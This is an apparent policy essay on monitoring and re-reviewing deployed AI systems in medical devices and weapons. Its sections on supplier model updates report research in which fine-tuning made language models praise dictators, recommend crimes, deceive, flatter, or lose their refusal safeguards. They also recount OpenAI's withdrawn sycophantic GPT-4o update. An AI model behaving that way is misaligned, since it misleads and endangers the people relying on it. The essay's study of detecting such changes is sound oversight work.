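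Changes in inputs can give the earliest warning, since a hospital knows when it installs a new scanner. But many such changes are harmless, so they justify testing the program, not switching it off. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's research program to develop tools that detect changed inputs, monitor outputs and find the causes of changes in performance.

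A rise in overrides is ambiguous, because radiologists who dismiss more flags than they used to may be seeing more false alarms or may have lost patience with the program.

### How long a fall takes to detect

Suppose the hospital wants to know if the program's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The formula for testing an update also works here:

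n = [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1 ]² ≈ 69 confirmed bleeds.

With 40 scans a day, 5% of which show a bleed, the hospital confirms two bleeds a day and needs about five weeks. In that time, a program at 80% would miss about 14 bleeds instead of seven. Smaller falls take far longer to detect:

| Fall in sensitivity from 90% to | Confirmed bleeds needed | Time at one hospital |
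|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 5 weeks |
| 85% | 252 | 18 weeks |
| 88% | About 1,470 | 2 years |

The hospital would investigate if the program missed 12 or more of the 69 bleeds. A program that still catches 90% of bleeds would miss that many 4% of the time. One that catches 80% would miss that many 75% of the time, slightly below the rate given by the formula. With ten checks a year, a program that stays at 90% has about a one-in-three chance of causing at least one false alarm. This is tolerable because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

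Ten hospitals of this size could together collect 69 bleeds in under four days. But if the program failed at just one of them, its pooled sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 89%. The maker therefore needs pooled results to find a bad update quickly, and separate results to find a problem at a single hospital.

### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations assume that radiologists find every bleed. Suppose the program's true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and radiologists, who have come to trust it, catch only half of the bleeds it misses. Of 100 bleeds, the program flags 80 and the radiologists find ten more. The hospital therefore records 90 bleeds and calculates a sensitivity of 80/90, or 89%, which is so close to the approved 90% that the fall is easy to miss.

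The remedy is to have a second specialist reread a sample of unflagged scans without seeing the first report. This is slow because, at 80% sensitivity, only about one unflagged scan in 90 shows a bleed. Rereading 900 scans would find about ten bleeds.

Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, raised a similar problem in a November 2026 talk covered in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), questioning how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but a brief glance does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors, so the hospital has to audit the human check as well as the software.

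### What adverse-event reports contain

In the United States, device makers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain harmful events to the FDA. A maker must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days to report, but only five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE.

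Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, account for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this contradicts its own breakdown, in which the four product categories with the most reports account for only 82%. About 91% of the reports concern malfunctions. Two concern deaths, neither of which appears to be related to the device.

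None of the 943 reports included the event's location, and 32% had no date, though an investigator looking for drift needs both. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate. Babic and colleagues point out that the two products with the most reports may simply have the most conscientious makers.

The main problem is that drift rarely shows in a single case, and better forms would not change that. A device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a healthy patient may still be working properly, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly malfunctioning. The CT program is expected to miss one bleed in ten, so no single miss proves that anything has changed. Doctors may also ignore a device that has become useless,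 and neither they nor the maker would think to report that.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers submit quarterly updates on performance and on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They concede that a maker may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already has a rule better suited to drift, which requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, though this still depends on someone noticing the incidents.

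Public reports also give poor warning of recalls. Of the 43 recalled AI devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 had no matching entry in MAUDE or in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries, though the researchers matched entries by name and may have missed some. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. Among the recalled devices with entries, the most common problem was how people used the device, which affected 12. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that makers had recalled 5.8% of an older set of devices, but only 5.2% had any reported adverse event.

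### FDA's search for better data

A regulator can also look for problems instead of waiting for reports. In July 2024, GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* described FDA as only starting to do this. FDA can order a maker to collect and analyze data on a device already on sale. But according to Coleman's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency considers this power limited and has acknowledged it lacks the resources to expand such monitoring significantly.

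The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in use, what prompts them to look more closely, and what they do when performance declines. It noted that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request proposed no new policy.

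The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, replied on the closing date, December 1, 2025. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, it wanted FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. The point about resources is fair, because a small hospital that does eight head scans a day would need almost six months to confirm 69 bleeds, even if it had the staff to count them.

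FDA does not appear to have turned the replies into rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text or images. The paper contains 26 questions and several options for matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion paper is not guidance. The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

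FDA has also hired ECRI to monitor AI devices in hospitals under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluations. The results are probably more than a year away, but they could be much more useful than adverse-event reports if ECRI records how often each device is used correctly and how often it fails.

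### Who can restrict, roll back or stop a system

Schabacker advised hospitals to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce an AI tool. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and restoring it. For the CT program, any radiologist could ignore a flag, and the head of radiology could suspend the program. Someone who does not depend on the program for daily work should probably decide when to restore it.

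Returning to the previous version is quick if the maker kept a working copy, but it does not solve every problem:

| What went wrong | Would the previous version help? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| An update made the program worse | Yes | Roll back |
| A new scanner changed the images | Probably not, because it would receive the same images | Restrict the program to the old scanners, or suspend it |
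| Someone discovered a flaw that was there from the start | No | Restrict or suspend the program until tests show when it fails |

A rollback can also bring back a security hole that the update had closed. Suspending the program would make some patients with bleeds wait longer, because even at 80% sensitivity it moves 40 of every 50 bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue.

The hospital should choose its limits in advance, as a maker does with acceptance criteria, because these consequences are hard to weigh calmly during an incident. It might investigate at 12 misses out of 69 and suspend the program at 17. A program that still caught 90% of cases would reach 17 misses less than once in 2,000 checks.

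Formal withdrawal is slower because FDA must notify the maker and offer a hearing before it can withdraw premarket approval from a device it finds unsafe. In the meantime, patients depend largely on the maker or the hospital being willing to take the device out of use.

With the drone, an operator can reject a target, a commander can ground the drones in one area, and the state can withdraw its approval everywhere. The state can do this without a regulator's permission, but it has to get the order to every unit that has the drone.

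### When the system is the same but people learn more about it

Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has studied how armed forces should respond when they discover a flaw in a system that has not changed. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) calls such a discovery an "epistemic transformation", a change in what people know about a system. In a factual transformation, the system or its surroundings change. He illustrates the difference with two invented cases.

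In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. The drones' software misclassifies a pattern in the region's traditional clothing, but only from a particular angle. Testers had included local clothing in their trials, but not from that angle. Several platoons have similar incidents.

In the second, officers use a chatbot to help analyze targets. It did well in tests and earlier deployments. Under pressure, the officers begin to write their requests in an urgent tone, and the chatbot responds by favoring speed over accuracy. After a month, a nongovernmental organization reveals in a report that many of the approved targets were civilians.

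Most re-review triggers depend on a modification or a new use, so neither case would lead to another legal review. No developer released an update, and the drones flew where their reviewers expected them to. Even the detailed list of triggers in US Directive 3000.09 would not apply. Belgium's 2018 procedure, which Kwik quotes, is an exception. It requires a new assessment if relevant information becomes available after the review, even if the weapon has not changed.

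The chatbot case is less clear-cut than Kwik suggests. The officers' requests had become more urgent than those in the tests, so the inputs had drifted even though the software was the same. A monitor that compared the wording of current requests with the wording in the tests might have detected the change within days. That warning, which was not available in the drone case, would have given someone a reason to check, although it would not have shown that urgency was dangerous.

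### Reviewing again and responding in the field

Kwik proposes that lawyers conduct an "iterative review". They would treat each approval as provisional, keep reviewing after the weapon enters service, and collect data from its use without waiting for complaints. If the data undermined a finding, they could revise it with immediate effect. In the drone case, he expects them to keep the approval but prohibit flights in regions where people commonly wear the patterned clothing. In the chatbot case, he thinks they could reasonably revoke the approval, because even if officers learned to avoid urgent wording, the chatbot might also react to anger or enthusiasm.

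Software that fails under rare conditions warrants another review, because every copy has the same flaw and will fail again whenever those conditions recur. A state would not normally review a rocket again after a freak frost made it malfunction.

Kwik expects a new review to take longer than the month in which his two cases unfold, so he also proposes "iterative assessment in deployment", in which commanders monitor the results of their attacks, share reports and act on them before the lawyers finish the review. Commanders need to share reports because each platoon may have seen only one accident.

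The invented anti-tank drone example shows how much sharing can help. At the drone's approved error rate, forces attack a civilian vehicle about once in 20 patrols. Suppose the true rate has risen to one in five. A platoon that flies ten patrols should then expect two such attacks. But even at the old rate, it would have at least two about 9% of the time, so its commander could reasonably blame bad luck. Ten such platoons should expect a total of 20 attacks in 100 patrols, and the chance of 20 or more at the old rate is less than one in a million.

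Commanders would rarely know the exact cause. In the clothing case, Kwik would accept several responses: grounding the drones, flying them only after surveillance has found no local civilians nearby, or using them only in defense where no local civilians are present. He would not accept flying them whenever nobody in distinctive clothing is visible. The clothing is in fact the cause, but the commander has no evidence for that yet and knows from the reports only that the victims were local civilians. Until someone finds the cause, the restriction should cover every plausible one. A hospital could follow the same rule. If the CT program began to miss more bleeds after a new scanner arrived, the hospital should check the misses on the old scanners before restricting the program on the new one alone.

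### Does the law require any of this?

Kwik concedes that Article 36 does not clearly require iterative review, since its wording covers only the stages up to a weapon's adoption. He offers iterative review as a recommendation for how the law should develop. Australia already comes close to this by monitoring whether weapons remain lawful in service. Kwik also admits that iterative review would be expensive, especially for states with few resources.

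He has a stronger legal argument for the commander's part, based on the duty to take precautions in attack. Once reports have made a flaw foreseeable, a commander who keeps using the system in the same way may be acting unreasonably.

Kwik accepts that a commander who never learned of a risk generally cannot be blamed for ignoring it, and that this ignorance can also rule out criminal liability. A commander who collects no reports is therefore legally safer than one who collects them and hesitates to act on them. Kwik avoids this problem by assuming that everyone acts in good faith. A state that did not want to rely on good faith could order its units to collect the reports, so that failing to do so would be a breach of duty.

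### The difficulty of investigating strikes

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had a bleed, but evidence of an attack's effects may be under rubble in territory that the attacker does not control. Assessment after an attack is the last of six phases in NATO's targeting cycle, but Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found serious weaknesses in American practice. Investigations receive too few resources, the data are often incomplete, and the work is slow where access is difficult. Most assessments cover whether the attack achieved its military purpose, not whether it harmed civilians.

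Even after a mistake is discovered, its cause may remain uncertain. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the error to reportedly outdated data. American forces were using AI to help identify targets in that war, but the article does not establish whether AI contributed to this strike. If software ranked the school as a target, investigators would need to know which version was running and what data it received.

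Kwik suggests that military AI should record all its inputs and outputs, much as an airliner's flight recorder does. But a drone that explodes when it hits its target would have to transmit the recording beforehand, and an opponent may be jamming the signal.

The operators' rejections would be a much faster source of evidence about the invented drone. If the software's error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, operators would reject about 19 civilian vehicles in five patrols instead of about five. The state could discover the problem within days, possibly before anyone was hurt. US Army doctrine already calls for units to learn from near misses. But rejections cannot reveal mistakes that operators fail to catch, so the state would still have to investigate a sample of attacks.

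Secrecy makes all of this harder for outsiders to check. A state has good reason to hide a flaw that its opponent could exploit, such as a pattern that makes the drone ignore a tank, but much less reason to hide it from its own weapons reviewers. Yet the unit that keeps the strike records and the lawyers who approved the weapon may work in different organizations, with different security clearances. The approval could require the unit to send its error reports to those lawyers.

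### Reporting duties for weapons

Article 36 does not require a state to report a weapon's failures to anyone, including the manufacturer, its allies or the public. The maker of a blood-sugar monitor has a stricter duty to report faults than an army using an autonomous weapon.

In the United States, the Senate's version of the 2026 defense authorization bill would require the Department of Defense to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS covered it in mid-2026. These requirements can become law only if they remain in the final text that both chambers pass.

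An incident-reporting rule for weapons could easily repeat the weaknesses of the FDA's database. If units reported only confirmed civilian deaths, Congress would learn nothing about attacks that nobody investigated, and could not tell whether ten incidents came from 50 patrols or 5,000. A more useful report would also give the number of patrols, the software version, the number of targets that operators rejected, and the share of attacks that anyone investigated.

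## Reviewing systems built on general-purpose models

An incident report can include the software version only if someone knows it. The version is often hard to find out when a product contains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which one company trains for many uses and others build into their own products. Suppose the maker of the CT program adds a function that briefly summarizes each flagged scan for the emergency doctor. The maker rents the language model from a supplier and sends each request over the internet.

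The summaries could then change without any release from the maker. The supplier might replace the model, or a hospital might fine-tune it on its own radiology reports. If an engineer adds "be brief" to the prompt (the written instructions sent with each request), the summaries might stop mentioning that a finding is uncertain. The model may also write differently, without being retrained, if the product stores radiologists' corrections in a memory and sends them with later scans. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* also lists changes to how a product looks up documents, filters its answers and coordinates its components. The approved baseline therefore has to record the prompt, the tools, the stored memory and the supplier's exact model version, as well as the maker's own code.

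The supplier's model is the hardest of these to describe precisely. It may determine how the product formats answers and which requests it refuses, yet the device's maker may have little information about the model, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) repeats the agency's existing principle that a maker who builds bought-in software into a device usually loses control over how that software develops, but remains responsible for keeping the device safe and effective. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorized any AI device whose model kept learning in use.

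### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

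The model's measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Later work found the effect again in GPT-4o but not in most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They did this twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Those two models both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the low count offers little reassurance to a maker that builds on a very large model.

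Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training. In the seven training runs where it appeared, the model had already learned an average of 93% of the task. A developer could therefore save copies during fine-tuning, test each one broadly, and release one saved before the misalignment appeared. The researchers could not do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's service gave them no access to intermediate copies, but training it much more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

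Misalignment can also take different forms. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Their 3,202 test items cover eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. A reviewer could not tell from a single score whether a model had started to deceive people or to invent facts.

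Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes the effect to a pattern of internal activity, resembling a bad character, that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical because, although its experiments also produced misalignment, the results were very sensitive to minor features of the training data. For instance, a difference in answer length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once.

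That sensitivity gives reviewers a reason to test more. If a detail as minor as answer length can determine whether a model misbehaves, nobody can judge an update safe by reading a description of its training data. Reviewers may eventually be able to choose their tests better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

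Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards, its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even small amounts of such data had this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful responses increased by about 6.5% for models of the standard design. A model with weakened safeguards may behave well until someone makes a request it should refuse, so a hospital that fine-tuned the summary function only to match its house style would probably not notice the problem.

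### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

Suppliers can also cause broad changes with ordinary updates to their own models. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

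OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The users' approval was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. Emergency doctors might similarly prefer summaries that sound more certain than the scans justify.

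ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI found the problem within about two days, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A hospital that does 40 head scans a day would have about eight flagged scans in two days, so its doctors might need months to notice that the summaries had become too confident.

### Testing more than the intended change

Both the insecure-code experiments and the GPT-4o update could have passed a test limited to their purpose, since the fine-tuned models learned to write insecure code and users liked the new GPT-4o. The harm appeared in behavior that nobody had set out to change. A small number of altered parameters, a small training set, or a short release note therefore does not establish that an update is minor.

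Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the summary function to follow the hospital's format. A narrow test would check the format of 500 new summaries, and all 500 could pass even if the model had begun to leave out uncertain findings. A broad regression test would rerun every case that the approved version passed. It would check whether the summaries were accurate and stated uncertainty, whether the function still refused requests outside its purpose, and how it answered questions unrelated to radiology.

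Reviewers need to ask many unrelated questions. If 1% of the answers to such questions are harmful, a test with 50 questions has a 61% chance of finding no harmful answers. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300 questions, as in the drone's trials. The questions should cover many subjects, because the harmful answers may cluster around a few. Reviewers should also ask each question several times, because the answers can vary. Domingues and colleagues collected ten answers to each open-ended prompt.

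Measuring harm separately from incompetence also helps. Domingues and colleagues score whether the model misbehaves, how coherent its answers are, and how often it refuses. If the summary function began to refuse half of all requests, its rate of harmful summaries would fall, but the emergency doctors would be worse off.

### What a reviewer can require

| Requirement | What the reviewer gains | How it can fail |
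|---|---|---|
| Pin a version: the supplier keeps running one fixed model | A stable model to compare with | The supplier may eventually retire it, and prompts and memory can still change |
| Notice of changes | Time to test before the switch | The supplier may think a change too small to announce |
| Broad regression test | A chance to find side effects | It covers only behavior that someone thought to include |
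| Limited functions | Fewer ways for a bad answer to cause harm | The remaining functions can still go wrong |
| Access under contract | Test results, logs and a description of each change | A small customer may have too little bargaining power |

A pinned version is the most valuable of these because it gives the maker time to use the others. In the contract, the supplier should commit to keeping the version running for a stated period at least as long as a full review takes. A maker could also run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier can replace it, but the maker would have to handle security and repairs itself.

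Notice alone offers less protection than it seems to, because a supplier may not announce changes it considers minor. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had said too little. A contract should therefore require notice of every change to the model, not just those the supplier thinks matter.

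The maker can also look for unannounced changes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, recounts the firm's 2024 proposal to rerun a fixed performance test every night to detect whether a cloud supplier had altered its model. Innolitics sells help with such testing, but the idea is sound and fairly cheap. The maker would need to compare the share of acceptable answers from night to night, since the exact wording will vary even if the model is the same.

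### Limiting what the language model does

In the diabetes app UpDoc, the language model has a limited role. FDA cleared the app in December 2025. In June 2026, its maker announced that the app was the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Patients with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set.

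A new language model therefore could not invent a dosing rule, but it could still pass the wrong number to the algorithm. Suppose 10,000 patients each report one reading a day by voice. If the old model records one reading in 1,000 incorrectly and the new one records three, the algorithm would still work correctly, but it would calculate doses from 30 wrong readings a day instead of 10.

FDA cleared UpDoc with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan covers changes that include new insulin products, more languages, a different app layout and new ways of entering data. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says that every update must pass all of its software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The public list of changes does not include replacing the language model. According to the summary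 published with FDA's clearance letter (2025), the maker would have to assess whether any change outside the plan needed a new submission.

An outsider could not check whether the model had changed. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that FDA's public record does not identify the model, its version or the prompts, although press reports in 2024 said that UpDoc used models from several suppliers. A hospital wanting a baseline for its own monitoring would have to get those details from the maker.

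### FDA's questions about supplied models

FDA has no specific rule yet for a supplier's update to a model inside a medical device, but its August 2026 discussion paper sets out possible approaches. The maker would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company had already tested the model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This makes sense because the prompt and other components can change how the model behaves. But FDA concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional tests on a representative sample (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

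FDA is considering a set of standard benchmarks instead. They would test, for example, whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose, admits uncertainty, and answers consistently when someone rephrases a question. After a change, the maker could rerun the benchmarks as a broad regression test. FDA has not decided who would have to approve the result. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change, with PCCPs as one way to handle changes the maker expects.

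PCCPs do not suit supplier updates well, because the CT program's maker cannot describe how a supplier will train its next model the way it can describe retraining its own. At most, the plan could specify the tests that any replacement had to pass. FDA would then have to accept a modification described as little more than "a newer model from the same supplier", which is much vaguer than the changes it has recommended for such plans so far.

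A proposed master file could supply some of the missing information. The supplier would give FDA confidential details about its model, and device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, FDA wants the file to include safeguards, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA recognizes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details. Suppliers might not participate if medical products are a small part of their business.

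FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. FDA has good reason to be cautious with supplied models, because a supplier could replace the model behind hundreds of devices on the same day. If the new model were faulty, monitoring would find the fault only after it had reached patients across those devices.

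### Rules for changed models in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply in addition to its rules on high-risk systems. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the legal provider of a new one, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields explains that if the company does not know how much computing power the original took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

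The insecure-code experiments fall far below this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples. If each had 500 tokens and the model had 200 billion parameters, the fine-tuning would take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about a millionth of the threshold. Training that makes a model praise dictators would thus leave its legal status unchanged.

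This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the threshold decides who has to document a model, and few people would want every hospital that adjusts a model to take on the duties of the company that trained it. But a device maker should not treat the threshold as a test of whether a change is safe. The threshold also does not cover the supplier's own updates. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that any further development by the original provider, however large, counts as part of the same model's life rather than a new model, so the provider's existing duties continue.

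California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers suppliers' updates to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers have to decide whether an update like OpenAI's of April 2025 would count. A report published on the day of release would also leave a device maker no time to test its product beforehand.

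| Rule | Supplier updates its own model | Device maker fine-tunes the model slightly |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Still the same model | The device maker does not become the model's provider |
| California's SB 53 | New public report if the modification is substantial | Probably no report |
| FDA's rule for cleared devices | New 510(k) if the update could significantly affect the device | New 510(k) on the same condition |

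Only the FDA's rule depends on how the change affects a particular product. Its weakness is that the device maker has to apply it and may not know the supplier has changed anything.

### Commercial models in military use

Armed forces that use commercial models face the same problem and are under official pressure to update quickly. A January 2026 strategy for the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, directs its AI office to have suppliers' latest models available for deployment within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls this goal "AI model parity". Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the ability to meet the deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion", and quotes a demand that the department be able to replace components "at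 commercial velocity".

A 30-day target is reasonable for models that draft letters or summarize regulations. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* announces GenAI.mil, a platform that offers staff commercial models, together with projects on drone swarms and software for managing battles. The 30-day target is harder to justify for a model that advises on military targets, like the chatbot in Kwik's example. Kwik expected a new legal review to take more than a month, so forces could receive the replacement model before lawyers had finished reviewing it. The supplier might have released another model by then.

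The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", according to Defense One (2026). This makes it harder for a reviewer to rely on a system's functions being limited, because a supplier that sold a model for office work could not use the contract to prevent its use in targeting. The limits would have to come from the department's own conditions of use.

The department does not appear to have published which model versions its forces use, how it tests a replacement, or whether its weapons reviewers see the results. The White House's June 2026 memorandum requires the government to know about and approve any material modification by a supplier, but a supplier may not recognize that a modification is material. OpenAI, for example, expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle.

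The department can meet the 30-day target and still carry out legal review if it separates office use from targeting. Office staff could receive a new model within the month while targeting staff kept the pinned version that lawyers had reviewed. The department would have to pay suppliers to keep old versions running, possibly on its own classified computers. It would also have to make sure nobody in a targeting cell switched to the newer model because it was faster.

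## Writing an advance change plan for a weapon

Pinning a model gives lawyers time to review its replacement, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the new version. For medical software, FDA can make part of that decision early by authorizing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). No state appears to have published an equivalent for weapons. Assaad and McFarland provide the closest legal analysis, but they studied a harder case, weapons that keep learning in combat.

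### Reviewing what a weapon might learn

Article 36 covers only the stages up to a weapon's adoption. Assaad and McFarland argue that, on a plain reading, before forces first used a weapon, lawyers would have to assess everything of legal importance that it might learn. The lawyers would need to predict which battlefield events would change the software, how it would change, and whether the weapon would still act lawfully afterward. Assaad and McFarland think this may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

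Many writers therefore favor reviewing weapons periodically while they are in service. But reviews are meant to prevent unlawful use, and a weapon that learns something dangerous between reviews could act on it until the next one. Assaad and McFarland argue that each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behavior and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. If lawyers are confident that all of this is lawful, forces never use an unreviewed weapon, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

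The difficulty depends on how freely the weapon can learn. Suppose the anti-tank drone could adjust only its confidence threshold, and only between 0.90 and 0.95. Raising the threshold can remove proposed targets but never add any. At 0.90, the drone mistook 5 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for armored ones, so every other permitted setting would produce at most five mistakes on the same images, and one test at 0.90 would cover everything the drone could learn. If the drone could retrain its whole recognition model on what it saw, no test beforehand would establish such a limit. Three hundred drones retrained on different images could also become 300 different weapons, each needing its own review.

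Assaad and McFarland also distinguish optimization from modification. Optimization improves how a weapon pursues a fixed goal, such as by learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving target. It needs no extra review unless it increases the risk of unlawful behavior. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a new kind of risk, does need extra review. A weapon that learned to attack targets closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed would therefore need a new review, even if it hit more of its targets.

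This distinction is more useful for designing a weapon than for sorting changes afterward. Engineers can stop software from attacking within a set distance of people it detects. Without such a limit, someone has to notice that the weapon has started attacking closer to civilians, and by then it may have harmed them. But strict limits remove much of the benefit of learning. For example, a drone that can only become more cautious will never learn to recognize a new enemy vehicle.

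Retraining a locked model avoids most of these problems. The manufacturer produces one new version, the state tests it before any drone runs it, and every drone receives the same software. An advance plan is therefore much more promising for retraining than for learning in combat.

### A one-page plan for the drone

Suppose the opponent begins using a wheeled troop carrier that the drone usually ignores, because its training images included none. The manufacturer needs several months to collect images. In the meantime, the state's lawyers approve this plan:

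| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The manufacturer may retrain the recognition software once, so that it also proposes the new carrier as a target. |
| Forbidden changes | The confidence threshold, camera and break-off function stay the same. The automatic attack mode stays off. The drone does not learn in the field. The plan adds no other target and no new place, hour or weather. |
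| Tests | On 2,000 civilian vehicles that the manufacturer has not seen, the new version mistakes at most 12 for armored vehicles, and at most six more than version 1 does. Operators using the new version reject all of 300 marked ambulances with the carrier's chassis. A separate team spends two weeks trying to fool the software and reports to the lawyers. |
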